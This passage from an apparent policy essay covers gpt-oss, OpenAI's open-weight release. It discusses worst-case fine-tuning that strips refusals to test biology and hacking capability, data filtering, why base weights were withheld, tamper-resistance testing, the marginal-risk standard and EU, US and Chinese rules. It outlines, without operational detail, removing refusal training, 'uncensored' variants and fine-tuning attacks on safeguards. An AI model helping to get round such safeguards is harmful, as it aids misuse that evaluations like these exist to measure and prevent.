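The first row shows the effect of refusal training most clearly. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version did better than the experts. The other tests use harmless laboratory questions, which the released model generally didn't refuse. A refusal score can't measure how much of that harmless-looking knowledge an attacker could use.

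The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests. OpenAI later ran its own comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser but did not fine-tune any of the open models they compared it with, so they probably overstated its lead. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. This conclusion is more convincing because gpt-oss added little even with the advantage.

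The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because a model that roughly matches o3 may not be far below the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but by July 2025 it was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. The researchers also acknowledge that their training dataset was small and their software simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more capability from the model.

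### Results in cybersecurity

The researchers trained another version on 264 competition-style hacking exercises. Its score on harder, professional exercises it had not seen improved by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither it nor the other models tested completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

Removing refusals could not help much, because the original model had never refused these exercises. Web browsing didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon on a promising approach.

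Someone could also let the model try an exercise many times. The researchers estimated the share of exercises solved within *k* attempts as

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If every attempt were independent, α would be 1. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional exercises. Someone searching a copy of open-source code could afford that many failures, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off alarms long before then.

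These results may not apply to models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which have had much more general training on long computing tasks. That kind of training can fix the weaknesses OpenAI's researchers identified, but they tested only a relatively short training run focused on hacking. A similar test on a current model would have to include both kinds of training.

### What the study found about data filtering

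OpenAI halved several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. To see whether this had mattered, the researchers trained both models to stop refusing and then compared them. The two performed similarly on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if halving the data had worked, but it did not.

The researchers conclude that filtering did not bring easy gains in safety. But they tested only the effect of the halving. They don't report training a version of either model without the GPT-4o filters, so the effect of those filters is unknown. The two models may also have differed in other ways that hid a small effect.

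OpenAI's researchers suggest one benefit is that an attacker might gain little from giving gpt-oss more biology data, but they did not test this. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might improve the model's dangerous abilities more than reinforcement learning did. When EleutherAI tested something similar on its own filtered models, the models' scores rose slowly. OpenAI's study is therefore better evidence of what an attacker can do by removing refusals and adding practice than by restoring missing knowledge.

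### How the results affected the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models had not reached High in either field. OpenAI says the findings informed its decision to publish.

Experts from SecureBio and the evaluation organisation METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang, reviewed the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked most urgent. In response, it added more training on finding errors in protocols and created the test that uses unpublished protocols.

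One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was to measure how well open models could handle requests that closed models refuse. An attacker could use a stronger hosted model for most of a project and turn to gpt-oss only for the steps that the hosted model refused. OpenAI answered that its closed models rarely refused the harmless questions used in most of its tests, so the measurement would show little. The combined risk is still worth measuring with questions that those models refuse more often, because handling refused requests is one of the few ways a weaker model that never refuses could help someone who already has access to a stronger one.

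The study is also indirect evidence about why OpenAI did not release the base models. OpenAI decided that gpt-oss was safe enough to publish even if someone removed its refusals, so a base model's lack of refusals would not by itself have made it fail the test. But the researchers did not start from the base model, so OpenAI would have had to test it separately.

### Possible reasons for withholding the base models

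One plausible reason is that OpenAI wanted the model to behave safely by default. It told developers that gpt-oss offered the same safety standards as its recent hosted models, which it could not have said of a base model. News reports would probably have featured a base model's dangerous answers, and OpenAI had even more reason to avoid this after a delay over security. But its own tests assumed that attackers would remove the refusals, so safe defaults would do more to protect ordinary users and OpenAI's reputation than to prevent the most serious attacks.

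OpenAI may also have had no use for a base release. It designed gpt-oss to follow instructions, call tools and reason at length, and it compared the models with its o3-mini and o4-mini. Releasing the base versions would have meant documenting and testing more models for a small group of researchers and specialist developers. OpenAI may never have made a separate decision to withhold the base models.

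Copyright could also have influenced the decision, since a base model will readily continue an excerpt from a book it has memorised. VentureBeat reports that Jack Morris's modified version of the smaller model reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried. The sample is tiny, but the result shows that some memorised text remained in the published weights. Withholding the base model made this text harder to extract but did not remove it. OpenAI might have considered that worthwhile, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

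Another possible motive is secrecy about how OpenAI trains its models. Fortune (2025) reported that the company kept the training data and methods behind its most advanced models private. If OpenAI had also released the gpt-oss base models, a competitor could have compared the two versions to measure exactly what post-training had changed. It could also have sampled text from the base models for clues about the pretraining data, which some critics thought was largely synthetic. However, OpenAI let users see the models' full reasoning, which competitors can train their own models to imitate. If protecting its post-training methods had been the main concern, OpenAI would have done better to publish only the base models.

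The file format is the least convincing explanation. OpenAI compressed most of the weights to about 4.25 bits each during post-training. If the larger model's base version used 16 bits per weight, a common format, its 116.8 billion parameters would take up about 234 GB, more than three times as much as the published files. It would have been less convenient to run and wouldn't have fit OpenAI's description of an efficient model. But Moonshot AI published the much larger Kimi K2 base model, so size alone doesn't prevent a release. OpenAI could also have compressed the base model separately, perhaps with some loss of quality.

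The explanations that best fit OpenAI's public statements are that it wanted the model to be safe by default and that it wanted to release a finished product. Both could be true. Copyright and secrecy may also have been reasons. The format may explain why releasing a base model would have taken extra work, but not why OpenAI never discussed releasing one.

### Did withholding them reduce the risk?

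Publishing only post-trained weights probably made little difference to a determined attacker. OpenAI's researchers removed almost all refusals without damaging the model's general abilities, and within two weeks of the release an outsider had restored base-like behaviour in the smaller model.

The published models may even be more useful to such an attacker than the base models would have been, because OpenAI post-trained them to reason through problems, search the web and run code.

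However, an attacker who wanted to restore the filtered biology might find the original base model easier to train, just as some earlier checkpoints are easier to train in general skills. Morris's version may not have the same advantage, because he did not recover the original weights. He says he reproduced the base model's pattern of outputs with some error. OpenAI could test whether this matters by training its private base model and the published version on the same harmless subject, one missing from their training data, and comparing how quickly they learn it.

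Refusal training more clearly benefits people who never alter the model. A teenager asking about self-harm, or a customer using a company's chatbot, gets the model's default behaviour. On the harder test set, 91.0% of gpt-oss-120b's replies to requests for self-harm instructions were safe, compared with 73.5% for the hosted GPT-4o.

Many of these people don't know which model they are using. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. If a company builds a product on such a model without adding its own filters, the model's refusals may be the only protection its customers have.

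Refusals also make casual misuse a little harder. Someone who impulsively asks gpt-oss for dangerous instructions will usually get a refusal, and some people will give up rather than look for a jailbreak or another model. The obstacle is small, though, because people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and downloading one takes no more skill than downloading the original. Nobody seems to have measured how many people refusals deter. Researchers could get a rough idea by comparing download counts for the original and uncensored models, although many people choose the uncensored ones for harmless reasons.

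OpenAI would have kept most of these benefits even if it had published the base models too. Ordinary users would still have chosen the assistant because it is easier to use, and businesses would still have built their chatbots on it. Withholding the base models therefore adds much less protection than refusal training does. It mainly keeps one more model without refusals off the internet, and that model would be awkward to use.

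Researchers lost more, because without the original base models they can't measure exactly what OpenAI's post-training changed, or test what the models had learned about biology before refusal training. They can fine-tune the published models to stop refusing, but they can't be sure whether an answer reflects pretraining, OpenAI's post-training or their own changes.

Some critics objected to releasing any weights. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi argued that OpenAI had given in to pressure and that not releasing open weights at all had been the effective safeguard. Keeping that policy would also have kept the more capable post-trained models private, and people would have lost everything they now use them for.

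### Later releases and other developers

OpenAI kept to this practice with its next open-weight language models, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which it released later in 2025 in the same two sizes. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* describes them as fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. A business writes its own safety policy, and the model judges whether a message or reply breaks it. Businesses can use this to replace some of the monitoring that a hosted model would have. OpenAI's help page lists both families and mentions no base weights for either.

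In April 2026 OpenAI published another open-weight model, Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in text. According to The Decoder, it labels text rather than generating it, so it has no refusals to remove and is little evidence of OpenAI's policy on base models. OpenAI listed no open-weight models among its releases between September 22 and November 4, 2026. The company has therefore had few occasions to change its practice.

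Other developers have also held back base weights for some models. Alibaba withheld them for its two largest Qwen3 models, and Moonshot AI apparently did the same for Kimi K3. Meta announced no base weights for its open models of 2026, a change from Llama, though it may have had commercial reasons.

Developers withhold training data even more consistently. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

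## What should a developer show before publishing a base model?

A developer that relies on filtering alone has to show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge and that users can't easily put it back. Few developers publish evidence on either point. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025. For six of the models, the developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, in two cases in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with its model, gpt-oss. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't rely on unreported work.

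### What the filter covered and what it missed

The developer should name the subjects it filtered, since "harmful content" is vague. For each stage of training, including mid-training and any instruction data, it should say whether the filter ran and what share of the text it removed. If it publishes checkpoints, it should also say when filtering began. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power this used, which makes it hard to work out why one filter succeeded and another failed.

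A complete account of this kind shows what the developer tried to remove, but it can't show that the filter worked or that the list of subjects was complete. A very detailed list could help attackers, so the developer might ask outside specialists to review it in confidence.

The filter's error rates come next. Wrongly removing harmless documents hurts users, while missing hazardous ones weakens the safeguard. Misses are hard to measure because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose reviewers read *n* documents chosen at random from those the filter kept, and find nothing hazardous. They can then be 95% confident that the hazardous share of the kept documents is below about

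3/*n*

If one document in 10,000 was hazardous before filtering, the reviewers would have to read 30,000 kept documents and find none hazardous to show that the filter had removed any. To show that it had caught 95% of the hazardous documents, they would have to find none in 600,000. A language model could read that many, but its mistakes would affect the result.

A cheaper method is to plant known hazardous documents in the data and count how many the filter removes, but the developer can only plant material it already recognises. EleutherAI's 98% catch rate has a similar limitation. Even an accurate measurement doesn't show whether the missed documents are enough to teach a model the subject, and Anthropic's failed two-step filter is a reason not to assume they are too few.

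### A comparison with an unfiltered model

The best evidence that a filter worked is a comparison between two models that differ only in the filtering. If the filtered model does much worse on the hazardous subject and about as well on everything else, the filter is the likely reason. Without this comparison, a low score on the hazardous subject may just mean that the model is weak.

Few developers will pay for a second full-sized training run, but they can train pairs of small models at several sizes before the main run, which would expose a bad filter early. Otherwise, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may discover the failure only at the end of a long run and have to start again. No one yet knows how to predict from small pairs how the filter will perform on a model a hundred times larger.

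The test also has to be long enough. For a model that answers a share *p* of *q* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*q*)

A score of 35% on the 868 questions that EleutherAI kept has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a gap of eight or nine points is convincing. On a private test of 100 questions about truly dangerous material, the margin would be about nine points, so a reassuring score could easily be due to chance.

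The developer should run these tests on the exact weights it plans to publish, including every checkpoint. It should also briefly train both models to answer questions, in case the base model has learned facts that don't appear in its raw output. A pass would be good evidence that the model lacks the tested facts, but it might still contain other hazardous facts or be able to work out the missing ones by reasoning at length.

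### Fine-tuning tests

Casper and colleagues accept that anyone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards on any open model. A fine-tuning test can therefore only measure how hard this is, and the developer should report the money, data and expert time required. The number of training steps means little by itself, because each step costs little money.

Someone other than the safeguard's designers should run the attack. Research on post-training defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other researchers attacked such defences, the best survived only several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, since one step usually covers several examples. Such results are hard to compare because researchers variously count tokens, steps, computing and effort, and have no agreed measure.

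Fine-tuning is also only one kind of tampering. Users can delete some of the weights, compress them, merge the model with another or train a new model on its outputs. No existing set of tests covers all of these, and a safeguard that withstands one attack may fail against another. Even for fine-tuning, the result depends on the learning rate, the training method and above all the data. Testing only a few weak attacks will make the safeguard look stronger than it is, so a developer should search for the strongest attack its resources allow and report which attacks succeeded and which failed.

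Tests for hacking ability should include reinforcement learning on ordinary computing tasks, since Moonshot's comparison suggests that much of the ability can come from such training.

### Tests with documents and tools

The developer should also give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same documents and search tools, and compare them on long, harmless tasks.

Human experts are better than other people at finding specialist answers on the web, and Casper and colleagues think models with specialist knowledge may have the same advantage. A model that knows no virology might choose poor search terms or fail to recognise an important paper. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

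Passing the test would show that the model's missing knowledge still limits it when it can look things up. It would not cover an attacker who knows which documents to supply, or who has a better-informed model choose them. No known safeguard reliably stops such attackers, so a developer worried about them would need a reason to publish other than this result. The result could also go out of date, because people can connect old weights to better search tools.

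Before publishing the weights, a developer can give a small group access to a hosted copy to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. For a base release, the hosted copy would have to be the base model itself, because a chatbot built on it may behave very differently. A trial without incidents is weak evidence about serious misuse, though, since anyone planning harm has good reason to wait until they can download the weights and run the model privately.

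Casper and colleagues also discuss running part of a model on the developer's server and the rest on the user's machine. Constant communication between the two slows the model down, and nobody knows how easily attackers could reconstruct the hidden part of a large model. This might work as an intermediate stage, but the protection ends once the developer publishes the hidden part.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

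Anyone with the published base weights can repeat the knowledge tests, the fine-tuning and the tests with supplied documents, and can compare the model with others of similar general ability. An unusually low biology score could mean that the filtering worked or that the training data contained little biology before filtering.

Outsiders can more easily disprove than confirm a developer's claim that filtering left a base model without knowledge of a subject. If the model reliably gives precise facts from that subject, the claim is false, because either the filter missed something or the model can infer the facts. Failure to give them is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a better prompt or more training might bring them out.

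Without the training data, outsiders can't measure the filter's error rates or train a matching model on the unfiltered data. They also can't tell whether the developer removed hazardous documents or never collected them, though that distinction hardly matters to someone interested only in what the model knows.

Statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently may make it possible to check where a model's weights came from. Casper and colleagues say that comparing one pair of models takes little compute. The tests could expose a developer that claims to have trained a model from scratch on filtered data but started from another company's unfiltered model. Current methods work less well on merged models and on distilled models, since distillation need not copy any of the old model's weights.

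In principle, a developer could publish a cryptographic proof that its training run left out certain data, without revealing the rest. Producing such a proof for billions of weights and trillions of pieces of data currently takes far too much computing. The proof would also show only that the run followed a stated rule, which might not cover a whole subject that should have been left out.

An independent auditor with confidential access to the filter, the removed documents and a sample of the kept ones could answer more of these questions today. Confidentiality matters because anyone who wants to undo the filter could use the removed documents as a ready-made training set. The public would have to trust the auditor, but that is better than having to trust the developer alone.

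### The marginal-risk standard

Even a base model with some dangerous knowledge may add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The marginal-risk standard compares two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes the harm people could do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for gpt-oss, and Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier of hacking ability rests on similar reasoning.

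The best argument for the standard is that withholding a model prevents harm only if attackers have no good substitute. If equally capable weights are already on thousands of computers, withholding another set disadvantages researchers and businesses and barely slows an attacker. A rule that ignored substitutes could also block a model for providing information found in any university library.

The main difficulty is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose a rule allows each new model to score up to ε points above the best one already available for download. If the best score starts at *c*₀, then after *n* releases it can reach

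*c*ₙ = *c*₀ + *n*ε

If the score starts at 30% and each release may raise it by up to five points, ten releases could take it to 80% without any developer breaking the rule.

The baseline for hacking ability rose quickly in 2026. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks in the government tests before its weights came out in July. Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights two weeks later. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), Anthropic recorded complete exploits in 50 of GLM-5.3's 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for its own Claude Mythos Preview. The two sets of tests may have used different software and settings, so the comparison isn't exact. But a developer using GLM-5.3 as its baseline in September could justify releasing a much more capable model than it could have in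 July.

Another objection is that two developers can each excuse a release by pointing to the other's plans. Models with equal test scores can also differ in ways that matter to attackers, such as whether they run on a laptop or need a room full of processors. Casper and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and ask researchers to stay open to evidence in either direction.

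One remedy is to measure every release against a baseline from a fixed date. Another is to add an absolute limit, as OpenAI did by checking gpt-oss against its own "High" threshold. Under either remedy, a careful developer must still decide what to do once a competitor has passed the limit. Holding back still helps if it slows other developers or discourages them from following, but it helps much less if they would release similar models anyway.

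The standard is most convincing for a model that is clearly weaker than one already available, and least convincing for the most capable open model, because releasing that model raises the baseline for everyone else.

Filtering also does little to prevent deliberate misuse if an equally capable unfiltered base model is already public, so it matters most for the strongest open models.

### What the rules require

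As of December 2026, the rules that apply to open weights are a mixture of law, official advice and proposals.

| Rule | Status | Main relevance to base weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Duties for general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source releases |
| European Commission guidelines on the Act | Not binding | How the Commission decides what counts as one model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Detailed commitments on safety and security |
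| NIST guidance on misuse risk | Voluntary | Advice on assessing risk before release |
| China's interim export registration | Binding since October 16, 2026 | Registration before some transfers abroad |
| China's revised export catalogue | Proposed in October 2026 | Licences for the largest models, automatic for open-source releases |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says the Commission can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, these duties begin with pretraining and continue through later development.

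Open-source developers are exempt from some of this, mainly the documentation. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions: a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public access to the weights, the architecture and information about use. None of these conditions concerns hazardous knowledge, so a developer could qualify without filtering any training data.

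The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must also keep assessing risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act sets the threshold for this category at 10²⁵ training operations. Using the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴, a tenth of the threshold. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected these duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They will not apply to most research groups that publish base models and checkpoints.

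The Commission treats a base model and its post-trained versions as one model if the same developer makes them. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines count anything the original developer does after the large pretraining run, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company whose model poses systemic risk therefore can't avoid the extra duties by publishing the base version as a separate product. The guidelines are non-binding, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes, so a court could read the Act differently.

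Other developers become responsible for a new model only if they use more than about a third of the original training compute. Nearly everyone who restores filtered knowledge would fall below this threshold. EleutherAI's longest attack, for example, used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, reports seeing institutions materially change a model's abilities with fine-tuning that used far less than a third of the original compute.

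Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that accept its safety chapter agree to report their risk assessments and safeguards to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Google, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has accepted only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Allen Institute are not on the list. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

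The Code's signatories promise to protect their weights from theft, but the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. There is little point in guarding weights that are worse than free ones, but this baseline also rises with each stronger open release, which extends the exemption to more closed models.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its guidance on misuse of general-purpose models in January 2025. The draft advises developers to assess misuse risk before deployment and to consider marginal risk. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer can publish base weights without following it.

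China's proposal would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. It would restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters, which include Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives two alternative criteria: training compute above 10²⁶ operations and a place in the global top ten for capability. The proposal would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

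Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that open-source releases would receive automatic licences and that technology already public would be exempt. The consultation closed on November 15.

The registration requirement is already in force, however. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, China's Ministry of Commerce requires exporters to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The requirement appears to cover open releases, since a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained open-source rights. While the requirement was in force, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is above the proposed size limit.

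The size and data criteria don't depend on whether a developer has filtered out hazardous biology. The proposal deals more directly with hacking. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. The published explanations don't make clear whether either rule would cover a general-purpose model that can do both.
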